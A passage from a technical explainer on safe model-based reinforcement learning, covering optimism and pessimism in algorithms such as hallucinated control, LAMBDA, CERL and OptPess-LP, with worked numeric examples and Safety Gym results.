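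The exponent $T$ makes the bound weak for long episodes. If $L_\sigma \beta_K$ is 2, the first factor is about 1,000 for episodes of 10 steps and about a million for 20. For the pendulum episodes, which had 400 steps, it has 121 digits. The bound therefore guarantees that the agent eventually learns, but gives no useful estimate of how soon. The factor is exponential because errors build up from step to step. The simulated and real robots start in the same place and drift apart in the first step. In the second step they are in different places, where the dynamics and the uncertainty may differ, so the gap can grow by a constant factor with each step.

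Pessimistic cost estimates also get looser as episodes get longer. In the corridor, the possible positions spanned ±0.2 metres after one step and ±0.6 after two. The bands also allow a floor that is slippery at one spot and sticky a few centimetres further on, in whatever pattern does the most harm, though real floors are rarely like that. The highest cost within the bands may therefore come from an implausible model, and that estimate can keep a safe policy out of the safe set.

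### Replacing the second controller with a margin

*Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning* (Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues, 2024) avoids the second search. Its algorithm, Safe-M³-UCRL, controls a very large number of identical agents, such as the vehicles of a ride-hailing company. It tracks the distribution $m_t$ of the whole fleet over the city rather than each vehicle. A safety score $h(m_t)$ must be at least $C$ at every step, rather than in total over the episode. The score might measure how evenly the vehicles are spread, so that outlying districts still get service.

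The algorithm uses one hallucinated controller, which maximises reward. The simulated distribution $\tilde m_t$ is therefore too favourable, and meeting the constraint in simulation would not be enough. Jusup and colleagues calculate a limit $w_t$ on how far the simulated distribution can be from the true one. If the score changes by at most $L_h$ per unit of distance, the true score is at least $h(\tilde m_t) - L_h w_t$. They build this margin into the objective with a *log-barrier*:

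$$\max_{\pi}\; \max_{\eta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + \lambda \log\big(h(\tilde m_{t+1}) - C - L_h w_{t+1}\big)\Big].$$

Suppose the score must be at least 0.80 and the margin is 0.05. A simulated score of 0.86 then guarantees a true score of at least 0.81. As the simulated score falls towards 0.85, the logarithm goes to minus infinity, so the planner stays away from the limit.

In a simulation built on vehicle trajectories from Shenzhen, the fleet had to meet demand during three evening peak hours. Jusup and colleagues measured how spread out the vehicles were by entropy, which is highest when vehicles are equally common everywhere. Demand had 67% of the maximum entropy, and they required the fleet to have at least 85%. Within 80 simulated days, the learned policy had converged to the one they computed with known dynamics, and it satisfied the constraint throughout execution.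 An unconstrained policy served the demand well but left the vehicles too concentrated.

A margin is easier to compute than a worst case but cruder, because it depends on general limits on how fast the dynamics, the policy and the uncertainty can change. It doesn't account for whether the simulated errors would make the fleet less safe. Early in learning, the margin may be so wide that no policy passes. The fleet must also start each episode in a safe distribution, which the algorithm can't arrange by itself.

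### Worst cases only

Hallucinated control is also useful without optimism. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer et al., 2022) uses $\eta$ to check the actions of a policy that another method has trained for reward alone. The goal is to keep the robot out of unsafe states with high probability for a set number of steps, which is stricter than keeping an average cost within budget.

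Before the robot acts, the agent trains a backup policy in simulation. Training minimises the cost over policies while maximising it over $\eta$, so the backup policy learns to cope with the worst plausible dynamics. At each real step, the reward-seeking policy proposes an action, and the filter looks for the closest action that leaves the robot recoverable. An action does so if the backup policy can keep the pessimistic cost estimate below a threshold even after the worst next state in the band. If the estimate is already above the threshold, the backup policy takes over. Because the agent has worked out the backup policy's worst-case costs in advance, the filter only has to search one step ahead while the robot is moving.

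In a simulated aircraft that had to keep its pitch angle below zero, the filter was the only one of four methods to avoid every violation, and its return was comparable to the others'. In the half-cheetah task, which required an average speed below 2, the filter and a rival model-based method, Safe-CEM, both avoided violations, but the filter had a higher return. Curi, Lederer and colleagues say the tasks differ because a half-cheetah that does nothing stops, whereas an aircraft that does nothing does not correct its pitch and so needs a learned backup policy.

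The guarantee holds only if the backup policy can bring the expected cost down over time from any safe state and the agent finds the true worst-case $\eta$. In both experiments, the first ten episodes came from a random policy that happened to be safe from the chosen starting states. The filter also does not lead the robot towards data that would make the filter less strict, so a greedy reward-seeking policy may keep to whatever the filter allows at the start.

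### When someone else is pushing too

So far, the only opponent has been imaginary. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, published in April 2026, adds a real one. When a car merges into a busy lane, its next position relative to the traffic depends on its own action and on how the other drivers react. The paper's algorithm, RHC-UCRL, treats those drivers as an adversary with a policy $\bar\pi$ of its own. It measures safety by a utility $J_u$, where more is better, and requires at least $b$ whatever the adversary does:

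$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\bar\pi}\; J_r(\pi, \bar\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{\bar\pi}\; J_u(\pi, \bar\pi) \ge b.$$

The driver who delays the car most may not be the one who endangers it most. In this invented example with known dynamics, the other driver can block the car early or speed up late, and the safety utility must be at least 4. Each cell gives the reward, then the safety utility.

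| Way of merging | Driver blocks | Driver speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 5, 9 | 9, 2 |
| Steady | 4, 5 | 4, 5 |
| Cautious | 3, 7 | 3, 7 |

Bold merging is unsafe, because its utility falls to 2 if the driver speeds up. Steady merging is the best of the other two.

The primal-dual algorithms described earlier rely on the usual Lagrangian method, which solves an ordinary problem with the combined reward $r + \lambda u$. With an adversary, a single driver minimises this sum. Bold merging scores the smaller of $5 + 9\lambda$ and $9 + 2\lambda$, steady merging scores $4 + 5\lambda$, and cautious merging scores $3 + 7\lambda$. Bold merging scores highest for any $\lambda$ below 1.2 and cautious merging for any $\lambda$ above 1.2, so no weight makes the method choose steady merging. With a separate adversary for each term, bold merging would score only $5 + 2\lambda$, and steady merging would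 score highest for any $\lambda$ between 1/3 and 1/2. But the standard method requires a single game against one opponent, and the problem would no longer have that form.

RHC-UCRL penalizes only safety shortfalls. For each reaction, it subtracts $\lambda \max(0,\, b - J_u)$ from the reward, with a fixed and large $\lambda$. Safety beyond $b$ doesn't raise the score, so it can't make up for low reward or for danger elsewhere. With $\lambda = 30$, the worst-case scores are $9 - 60 = -51$ for bold merging, 4 for steady merging and 3 for cautious merging.

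The real algorithm doesn't have access to the true dynamics, so it also computes optimistic and pessimistic versions of both $J_r$ and $J_u$, each with its own hallucinated control. It uses the optimistic safety estimate when choosing the agent's policy, and the pessimistic estimates to choose the adversary that the agent faces in the next episode. If model uncertainty leaves a policy's safety utility anywhere between 2 and 6, the policy passes a requirement of 4 because its optimistic estimate is 6, although its true utility may be 2.

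RHC-UCRL is therefore closer to OptCMDP than to the optimistic-pessimistic rule. The paper proves that its total violation, counted the strong way, grows more slowly than the number of episodes, and leaves zero violation to future work. Like H-UCRL's bound, RHC-UCRL's bounds grow exponentially with episode length.

In the experiments, an adversary disturbed a balancing pole and a pendulum at every step. RHC-UCRL kept the cost of the balancing task below its threshold of 30, while an otherwise similar algorithm with no constraint persistently exceeded it from about episode 1,000. On the pendulum, the unconstrained algorithm earned more reward but stayed in the unsafe region. The experiments compared only these two algorithms, so they show that the constraint has an effect, but not how much safety is lost by using the optimistic estimate instead of a pessimistic one.

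### A bonus in place of the search

Hallucinated control adds one imaginary control for each state variable. A simulated humanoid with 21 real controls and 67 state variables would need 88, and for camera images the method is impractical. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, drop the search for the best model altogether. Their agent plans with the mean prediction only and adds an exploration bonus wherever the model is uncertain:

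$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + \lambda_n \lVert \sigma_n(s_t, a_t) \rVert\Big], \qquad s_{t+1} = \mu_n(s_t, a_t) + w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is random noise. This is still optimism, provided that $\lambda_n$ is large enough. At each step, the mean prediction is wrong by at most $\beta_n \sigma_n$. A wrong next state can change the rest of the return by no more than the agent could still earn. If the error is small compared with the noise, the predicted and true next states are almost equally distributed, and the change is small too. Adding up the steps gives

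$$\big|J_r(\pi, f^*) - J_r(\pi, \mu_n)\big| \;\le\; \lambda_n\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert \sigma_n(s_t, a_t) \rVert\Big],$$

so the mean model's return plus the bonus is never below the true return. The resulting regret bound grows as $\sqrt{K}$ times a factor for the difficulty of learning the model, and it contains $T^3$ instead of a constant to the power $T$.

The method is also faster than H-UCRL, which took about three times as much computing time on two small control tasks with Gaussian-process models and performed worse. Sukhija and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of solving H-UCRL's search in practice. They also added the bonus to Dreamer, an agent that learns from images. Most results stayed about the same, but when they penalized effort in two tasks, plain Dreamer failed and the version with the bonus earned far more reward. On a real radio-controlled car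 that had to drift into a parking space, the agent with the bonus learned the manoeuvre in 20 episodes. Without the bonus, the same agent succeeded in one attempt out of five and never left its starting position in the others.

The bonus rewards uncertainty even where every plausible outcome earns the same, whereas hallucinated control raises a policy's estimate only if some plausible outcome would earn more. The value of $\lambda_n$ in the theory is also very large, so Sukhija and colleagues tune it automatically in their main experiments, where the guarantee of optimism no longer strictly applies.

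The inequality above holds in both directions and for cost as well as reward, so an agent can also get a pessimistic cost estimate by adding the uncertainty term to the mean model's cost, as Wendl and colleagues' SOOPER algorithm does. The corridor example shows that this estimate can be far too high when the weight is set by theory. For one state variable and a cost of at most 1 per step, the weight is $\lambda = 2T\beta/\sigma_w$, where $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If that is 0.1 metres, $\lambda$ is 80. The robot passes through uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.2, so the cost estimate is $80 \times 0.3 = 24$, although two steps can't cost more than 2. A smaller weight would give a more useful estimate, but the agent would then need another reason to believe that the estimate is at least as high as the true cost.

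## How does LAMBDA apply the rule to a world model learned from images?

A robot that steers by camera can't measure its state directly. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, most of them irrelevant to the task, and doesn't show what is behind the robot. Hallucinated control is impractical with inputs that large, so LAMBDA (Lagrangian model-based agent), designed by As and colleagues, samples five complete world models that fit the data instead of searching for the best and worst plausible ones. It simulates the same policy in each and uses the highest reward and the highest cost it finds.

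### A state built from images

LAMBDA's world model is a *recurrent state-space model* (RSSM), a design that Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019. It compresses the images so far into a short list of numbers, the *latent state*, and learns how that list changes when the robot acts. One part of the latent state, $h_t$, is a memory that follows from the previous latent state and action. The other part, $z_t$, is random and covers what the memory doesn't settle:

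$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim \begin{cases} q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) & \text{if there is an image } o_t, \\ p(z_t \mid h_t) & \text{if there is none.} \end{cases}$$

While the robot drives, the model uses $q$, which takes the new image into account. In simulation there are no images, so the model uses $p$, which predicts from memory alone. Other networks reconstruct the image, the reward and the cost from the latent state $s_t = (h_t, z_t)$. The cost in LAMBDA's tasks is 0 or 1 at each step, so the model predicts the probability that it is 1.

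Training minimises

$$-\log p(o_t \mid s_t) - \log p(r_t \mid s_t) - \log p(c_t \mid s_t) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p\big),$$

summed over the recorded steps. The three logarithms penalise latent states that lose information about the image, the reward or the cost. The last term measures how far the guess $p$ is from the better-informed $q$. Reducing it teaches the model to predict several steps ahead without seeing anything.

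The random draws of $z_t$ represent aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is about the network's weights $\theta$. Early in learning, many settings of the weights fit the few recorded episodes equally well but predict different things about the parts of the room the robot has not yet visited.

### Five models from one training run

LAMBDA gets five models from one network instead of training five separate networks. It uses SWAG, a method from *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019). Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of data. If the adjustments stay relatively large, the weights keep moving around a region of good solutions, and SWAG fits a Gaussian distribution to the values they take.

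SWAG centres the Gaussian on the average $\bar\theta$ of the weights visited. To get each weight's variance, it keeps a running average of the squared weight and subtracts the square of the average weight. For example, if a weight takes the values 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, its average is 1.0 and the average of its squares is 1.02, so its variance is 0.02 and its standard deviation is about 0.14.

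Treating every weight separately would produce bad samples. If the predictions depend on the sum of two weights, training may raise one whenever it lowers the other. Separate draws could make both high at once, and the resulting model would contradict the data. SWAG therefore also stores the last $K$ deviations from the running average as the columns of a matrix $\hat D$. A new model is

$$\tilde\theta = \bar\theta + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\, \Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2}\, \epsilon_1 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\, \hat D\, \epsilon_2,$$

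where $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ contains the separate variances, and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are lists of independent standard normal numbers. The term with $\hat D$ moves the weights in the combinations in which training moved them. Each term supplies half of the total variance, so two weights are about half as strongly correlated in the samples as they were during training.

SWAG needs far less memory than a full table of covariances, which would have 100 trillion entries for a network with 10 million weights. With $K = 20$, SWAG stores 22 lists of 10 million numbers, and drawing another model takes almost no extra computation. However, all the samples come from the region around one solution. Maddox and colleagues found that the Gaussian fits the posterior well within such a region, but a network trained from a different starting point may end up in another region, which SWAG does not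 sample. The highest cost among five draws may also be well below the highest plausible cost, so LAMBDA's "pessimistic" estimate is not a guaranteed upper bound.

### From five simulations to two estimates

Between episodes in the real environment, LAMBDA improves its policy in simulation by repeating these steps:

1. Take a stretch of recorded images and compute the latent state where the simulation will start.
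2. Draw five sets of weights from the SWAG distribution.
3. In each of the five models, simulate 15 steps from the same start with the same policy.
4. Estimate the reward value and the cost value of each simulated sequence.
5. Keep the largest reward value and, separately, the largest cost value.
6. Use these two numbers to update the policy.

An episode in the experiments lasts 1,000 steps, and 15 steps are only 1.5% of that. LAMBDA therefore trains two more networks, called *critics*, to estimate the reward and the cost still to come. For reward, with $v$ for the critic's estimate, the value of a sequence follows from working backwards from its last step $H$:

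$$V_t = r_t + \gamma\big[(1-\kappa)\, v(s_{t+1}) + \kappa\, V_{t+1}\big], \qquad V_H = v(s_H).$$

The discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and gives later rewards less weight. The constant $\kappa$ sets how much weight the simulated sequence gets relative to the critic. The calculation for cost has the same form. The critics learn from the best reward values and the worst cost values, so their predictions beyond the fifteenth step are already optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost.

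Here is an invented set of results for one starting point.

| Model | Reward value | Cost value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Average | 4.2 | 1.2 |

LAMBDA uses model 2's reward value of 5.0 and model 3's cost value of 2.4. If the limit on the cost value is 2, LAMBDA treats the policy as too dangerous, although four of the five models predict a cost value well within the limit.

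LAMBDA keeps one model for all 15 steps, whereas hallucinated control can choose a new point within the error bounds at every step. LAMBDA's estimates are therefore less extreme, which avoids some absurd worst cases but may also miss good outcomes, as posterior sampling did in Curi and colleagues' pendulum task. LAMBDA can combine models only between 15-step sequences, through its critics.

### The augmented Lagrangian

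The policy update needs one number to increase, and LAMBDA has two estimates and a budget. Write $\tilde J_r$ for the optimistic reward estimate, $\tilde J_c$ for the pessimistic cost estimate, and $\Delta = \tilde J_c - d$ for the amount by which the cost estimate exceeds the budget. The ordinary Lagrangian method solves

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \tilde J_r(\pi) - \lambda\, \Delta(\pi).$$

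If $\Delta$ is positive, increasing $\lambda$ lowers the objective without limit, so the best policy must be within budget. If $\Delta$ is negative, the minimum is at $\lambda = 0$, where the objective depends only on reward. In practice, an algorithm changes $\lambda$ a little at a time, which causes the swings between risky and cautious policies described earlier.

LAMBDA uses the *augmented Lagrangian*, which lets $\lambda$ jump to its best value at once but charges for moving far from its previous value $\lambda_k$:

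$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \tilde J_r - \lambda \Delta + \frac{(\lambda - \lambda_k)^2}{2\mu_k}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives $\lambda = \lambda_k + \mu_k\Delta$, or zero if that is negative. Substituting this back leaves an objective that depends on the policy alone:

$$\max_\pi\; \tilde J_r - \Psi, \qquad \Psi = \begin{cases} \lambda_k \Delta + \dfrac{\mu_k}{2}\Delta^2 & \text{if } \lambda_k + \mu_k\Delta \ge 0, \\[2mm] -\dfrac{\lambda_k^2}{2\mu_k} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

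$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max(0,\; \lambda_k + \mu_k\Delta).$$

The coefficient $\mu_k$ never decreases, so the same excess counts for more later in training.

For the five models in the table, with a limit of 2, $\lambda_k = 0.5$ and $\mu_k = 1$, the excess is $\Delta = 0.4$. The penalty is $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.16 = 0.28$, and the objective is $5.0 - 0.28 = 4.72$. The slope of the penalty is 0.9, so a change that slightly reduces reward still improves the objective if it lowers the cost value by more than about 1.1 times the lost reward. If LAMBDA used the average cost of 1.2 instead, $\lambda_k + \mu_k \Delta$ would be $-0.3$, so the penalty would be constant and the update would depend only on reward.

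With $\lambda_k = 0.5$, the ordinary method would give cost a weight of 0.5 in this update and raise the weight only afterwards. The squared term raises the weight in response to the excess within the same update, which helps damp the swings.

LAMBDA can still run policies outside the safe set, because it penalises them instead of forbidding them. It runs whatever policy the latest update produced, even if the penalty hasn't yet brought that policy's estimated cost below the budget. This also means LAMBDA doesn't need a safe policy to start with.

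### Six tasks in Safety Gym

As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on simulated tasks from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Each task has a robot, a goal and things to avoid, and the layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe path. The robots are Point, which turns and moves forwards or backwards; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs, each with three controls. As and colleagues used the six tasks that Ray and colleagues recommend for researchers with limited computing power.

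| Task | What the robot must do | What adds to the cost |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | Reach a series of goals | Entering hazard zones |
| PointGoal2 | Reach a series of goals | Entering hazard zones (more of them), touching fragile vases |
| PointButton1 | Press the highlighted button | Hazard zones, moving obstacles, wrong buttons |
| PointPush1 | Push a box to a series of goals | Entering hazard zones |
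| CarGoal1 | Reach a series of goals | Entering hazard zones |
| DoggoGoal1 | Reach a series of goals | Entering hazard zones |

Every episode has 1,000 steps, and each unsafe step adds 1 to the episode's cost. The budget is 25, so on average up to 2.5% of the robot's steps may be unsafe.

LAMBDA received only 64 × 64 images as observations and trained for 1 or 2 million steps per task, with five random seeds. Ray and colleagues trained their agents for 10 million steps with the Point and Car robots and 100 million with Doggo. These agents were *model-free*, meaning they adjust a policy directly from experience without learning a world model. The table gives Ray and colleagues' averages over the six tasks. PPO is a standard algorithm that ignores the cost, and its scores are set to 1. TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian adjust a penalty on cost during training, and CPO (Constrained Policy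 Optimization) computes a new penalty coefficient for every update.

| Algorithm | Final return | Final cost above budget | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CPO | 1.021 | 0.573 | 0.677 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.565 | 0.025 | 0.322 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.38 | 0.056 | 0.323 |

CPO matched PPO's return but far exceeded the cost budget. The Lagrangian methods nearly met the budget but lost about half the return or more, and with the Doggo robot they barely learned to walk.

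LAMBDA was within the cost budget on all six tasks at the end of training. On PointGoal2, the most crowded of the six, it earned a return of 13.3 at a cost of 9.1. Yarden As and colleagues estimate a five- to tenfold improvement in sample efficiency. They also compared the algorithms after the same 1 or 2 million steps. LAMBDA's average return in that comparison depends heavily on DoggoGoal1, where its normalised score of 5.4 adds 0.9 to the six-task average.

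LAMBDA failed to learn PointPush1. As and colleagues explain that the box, which is in front of the robot when it pushes, hid the goal from the camera. To steer the box, the model would have to retain the goal's position from before the box covered it. Optimism about the dynamics could do little to help, because uncertainty about the dynamics was not the difficulty. The policy stayed within budget, but a robot that stands still would too, so we also need to look at the return to judge the policy.

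LAMBDA's cost of 9.1 on PointGoal2 is only 36% of the budget. Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) criticise LAMBDA for this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*. A less pessimistic agent could use the remaining 16 units of cost to take shorter routes, and might get more reward while still meeting the constraint. We would expect an agent that keeps its worst estimate of cost below the limit to leave some of its budget unused. However, some of the gap would exist even without this pessimism if the best route happened to have a low cost.

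### Costs during training

LAMBDA's final policy met the budget on all six tasks. To judge safety during learning, Ray and colleagues recommend the *cost rate*, the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. With a budget of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the average training episode is within budget if the cost rate is at most 0.025. LAMBDA's rate was higher than that on five of the six tasks, so its average training episode on those tasks was over budget.

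After equal numbers of steps, LAMBDA's normalised cost rate was 0.466, compared with 0.399 for TRPO-Lagrangian, a simpler algorithm with no world model and no pessimism. LAMBDA therefore did about 17% more harm per step of training. Equal length matters here because, as Ray and colleagues point out, a long run can lower the average enough to hide harm done at the beginning. However, LAMBDA needed far fewer steps to reach a good policy, so someone who stops training at that point may see fewer collisions overall, even at a higher rate per step.

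LAMBDA's design leads to high costs early in training. At first the world model has been trained on few collisions and can't predict them, so all five sampled sets of weights may give a dangerous move a low estimated cost. Even the highest of the five estimates is then low. The penalty also takes effect only once the estimated cost approaches or exceeds the budget.

### What the ablations leave open

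As and colleagues tested two variants of LAMBDA in an *ablation*, which removes part of a system to find out what that part contributes. The "unsafe" variant drops the constraint and maximises reward. It shows how the agent behaves without the constraint, but not whether the constraint works better with a pessimistic cost estimate than with an ordinary one.

The "greedy" variant is a more relevant comparison. It samples five models as usual but averages their values instead of taking the maxima. It did worse than LAMBDA and failed on PointButton1, where the robot has to dodge moving obstacles to reach the right button. Taking the maxima therefore helped, but the variant replaces both at once, so its failure has at least two possible explanations. Averaging the reward values may have given the agent too little reason to try unfamiliar routes, or averaging the cost values may have hidden dangers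 that only one of the five models predicted, so that the penalty switched on and off at the wrong times.

Testing two further variants would separate the explanations. One would average reward and take the maximum cost, and the other would take the maximum reward and average cost. Wendl and colleagues later ran similar tests on their own algorithm, SOOPER, varying the strength of optimism and pessimism separately. More pessimism made constraint satisfaction more robust but lowered performance. SOOPER starts from a safe policy and uses penalties and bonuses instead of maxima, so we can't infer from these results whether optimism or pessimism mattered in LAMBDA.

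There is some reason to doubt that optimism was the cause. All the Safety Gym tasks give *dense* rewards, with a bonus for every bit of progress towards the goal. In Curi and colleagues' experiments with such rewards, optimism made no difference on the robot arm, although it sped up learning on the half-cheetah.

Agents that use neither optimism nor pessimism have since done about as well as LAMBDA. One is Hogewind and colleagues' Safe SLAC, which also learns a latent state from images but has only one model. It trains a reward critic and a cost critic on the latent states and combines them with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, without simulating future steps. It was competitive with LAMBDA on all the same tasks except DoggoGoal1, and it avoids the extra computation of simulating every sequence in several models.

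*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) kept more of LAMBDA's design. One version of its agent simulates 15 steps and uses the same augmented Lagrangian, but with a single world model. On five image-based tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, an updated version of the benchmark, it earned rewards similar to LAMBDA's with 94.3% less cost after 2 million steps. It even learned the box-pushing task, by wedging the front of the robot into a gap in the middle of the box.

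Pessimism over several models is therefore not necessary for a low final cost. But the comparison doesn't show that pessimism is useless. SafeDreamer is built on DreamerV3, a much improved version of the agent underneath LAMBDA, and Huang and colleagues attribute part of LAMBDA's weaker results to that older design. They also aimed for almost zero cost rather than a budget of 25. Keeping cost low can also reduce reward. In tests with lidar and other sensor readings instead of images, *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) found that SafeDreamer had very few violations but lost a lot of reward, and that it stagnated on DoggoGoal1 while model-free algorithms learned the task.

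### CERL: pessimism without optimism

A later agent from the same research group drops optimism about reward and keeps pessimism about cost. As, Krause and Sukhija (2024), in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, call it CERL, for Cost-Efficient Reinforcement Learning. In the notation used here, it solves

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi, f_\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{i}\; J_c(\pi, f_{\theta_i}) \le d,$$

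where the $\theta_i$ are the weights of the models in an ensemble. CERL evaluates a policy's cost in every model and uses the worst result. For reward there is no search for the best model.

CERL also changes how the agent enforces the budget, using a log-barrier like the one that kept the ride-hailing fleet's simulated distribution away from its limit. The agent maximises the reward estimate plus $\eta \log(d - \tilde J_c)$, so the weight on cost is $\eta / (d - \tilde J_c)$. With a budget of 25, the weight is $0.05\eta$ when the pessimistic cost estimate is 5, $0.2\eta$ when it is 20, and $2\eta$ when it is 24.5. The pressure to reduce cost therefore builds before the policy reaches the limit, whereas LAMBDA's penalty, if $\lambda_k$ is zero, applies no pressure until the estimate exceeds the limit.

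A step that is too large could still carry the policy across the barrier, so the solver, LBSGD, shortens its steps near the limit, using assumptions about how fast reward and cost can change. Every intermediate policy stays within the constraint if those assumptions hold, the first policy is safe, and the gradient estimates are unbiased. In Safety Gym, a safe first policy is easy to describe because the robot starts in a clear area and can stay there.

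The experiments used the three tasks with the Point robot, with more obstacles than in the standard versions. The budget was again 25. CERL, LAMBDA and CPO each trained for 5 million steps with five seeds, and after every round of training the researchers ran the current policy for 10 episodes to measure its return and cost. Only CERL stayed within budget throughout learning. LAMBDA and CPO took about 1.5 million steps, or 1,500 episodes, to meet the constraint. At the end of training, CERL and LAMBDA outperformed CPO, and CERL's return was about the same as LAMBDA's except on the goal-reaching task, where LAMBDA's was slightly higher.

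An agent can therefore explore these rooms safely from images without optimism about reward, and lose very little. This doesn't show how much optimism helps, because CERL differs from LAMBDA in three ways: it has no optimism about reward, it uses an ensemble instead of SWAG, and it uses a log-barrier instead of the augmented Lagrangian. As, Krause and Sukhija credit the solver and the better uncertainty estimates for the improvement in safety. They don't discuss the missing optimism, and they describe LAMBDA as solving the same problem as CERL with a different solver. LAMBDA's small lead on the goal-reaching task could come from its optimism or from CERL's greater caution, and the experiments can't distinguish the two.

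The evidence for CERL's safety is experimental. According to the CERL paper, the solver's assumptions are hard to check in practice, and a formal guarantee is practically impossible in general. The theory of log-barriers was also incomplete for this kind of problem. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) reports that the general analysis shows only that the method reaches a point where small changes no longer help, within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and that this takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-7}$ samples. Halving the tolerance multiplies that number by 128. The 2023 paper proves stronger results for CMDPs, but for a method that learns without a world model.

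As, Krause and Sukhija divide safe exploration into three tasks: estimating a pessimistic safe set, improving the policy inside it, and expanding it. CERL does the first two. They write that expansion generally needs some form of pure exploration, in which the agent seeks out data for their own sake. *ACTSAFE*, which As, Sukhija and colleagues compared with LAMBDA, was designed to include such exploration.

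## How much optimism is needed to make up for the pessimism?

CERL did well without optimism about reward, but nothing guarantees that it will find the best safe policy. Such guarantees exist for problems with a finite number of states and actions. They rely on optimism, and the amount needed can be calculated.

As in constrained bandits, pessimism about cost can rule out the best safe policy. If that policy uses the whole budget, any overestimate of its cost excludes it. The agent then picks the remaining policy with the highest estimated reward, and that estimate may be lower than the excluded policy's true reward.

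Pessimism about cost can keep the agent from running the best policy all the time, but the agent can still choose at random between that policy and one it knows to be safe. If the reward bonus is large enough, the estimated reward of this mixture is at least the true reward of the best policy, and so is the estimated reward of whatever policy the agent picks instead.

### The one-step calculation

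In a one-step problem with budget $d$, the agent knows an option with reward $r_0$ and cost $c_0$, which is below the budget by $g = d - c_0$. The best option has reward $r^*$ and a true cost of at most $d$. The agent has rarely tried this option, so its estimates of the reward and cost may each be wrong by up to $\beta$.

To be safe, the agent adds $\beta$ to its estimate of the cost. The estimate may already be $\beta$ too high, so the pessimistic cost can be as high as $d + 2\beta$. If the agent picks the best option with probability $\gamma$ and the known one otherwise, the mixture stays within budget as long as

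$$\gamma\,(d + 2\beta) + (1-\gamma)\,c_0 \le d, \qquad \text{so it can use} \qquad \gamma = \frac{g}{g + 2\beta}.$$

For the reward, the agent adds a bonus of $\alpha\beta$. Its estimate may be $\beta$ too low, so the optimistic reward of the best option is at least $r^* + (\alpha - 1)\beta$. The mixture looks at least as good as $r^*$ if

$$\gamma\,\big(r^* + (\alpha-1)\beta\big) + (1-\gamma)\,r_0 \;\ge\; r^*.$$

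Write $\Delta = r^* - r_0$ for the reward that the known option gives up. The condition becomes $\gamma(\alpha-1)\beta \ge (1-\gamma)\Delta$. Since $(1-\gamma)/\gamma = 2\beta/g$, the error $\beta$ cancels and leaves

$$\alpha \;\ge\; 1 + \frac{2\Delta}{g}.$$

The first term, 1, covers the error in the reward estimate, as in any optimistic algorithm. The second term makes up for the share of time the agent has to spend on the known option. Because $\beta$ cancels, the agent can choose $\alpha$ before it has any data if it knows the gap and an upper limit on $\Delta$.

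Suppose the budget is 0.5, the known option has cost 0.3 and reward 0, and the best option has cost 0.5 and reward 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the mixture can give the best option a share of $\gamma = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5$, and the bonus needs $\alpha = 1 + 2/0.2 = 11$. Now suppose there is also a middling option with cost 0.5 and reward 0.6, and the agent already knows both values. The agent estimates the best option's reward at 0.9 and its cost at 0.6.

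| Choice | Pessimistic cost | Optimistic reward, $\alpha = 1$ | Optimistic reward, $\alpha = 11$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known option | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Middling option | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Best option | 0.7 (over budget) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Half known, half best | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

With $\alpha = 1$, the agent picks the middling option in every round. It loses 0.4 each time and never collects the data that would show that the best option is within the cost limit. With $\alpha = 11$, it picks the half-and-half mixture. This earns only 0.5 at first, less than the middling option, but the agent now tries the best option in half the rounds. The best option's share can rise to 83% once $\beta$ has fallen to 0.02, and to 95% once it reaches 0.005.

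If the known option cost 0.48 instead of 0.3, the gap would be only 0.02, the best option's share would start at 9%, and $\alpha$ would have to be 101. With a small gap, the agent can test the unfamiliar option less often and needs a much bigger bonus to make testing it look worthwhile. The formula also shows why the later bound by Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett improves when the known option is already good, since $\Delta$ is then small and there is little to make up for.

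### OptPess-LP

Liu and colleagues carried this argument over to episodes of several steps, where the agent must also learn how its actions change the state. Their algorithm OptPess-LP starts with a known policy $\pi_0$ of expected cost $c_0$. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps per episode, it does the following before each episode $k$:

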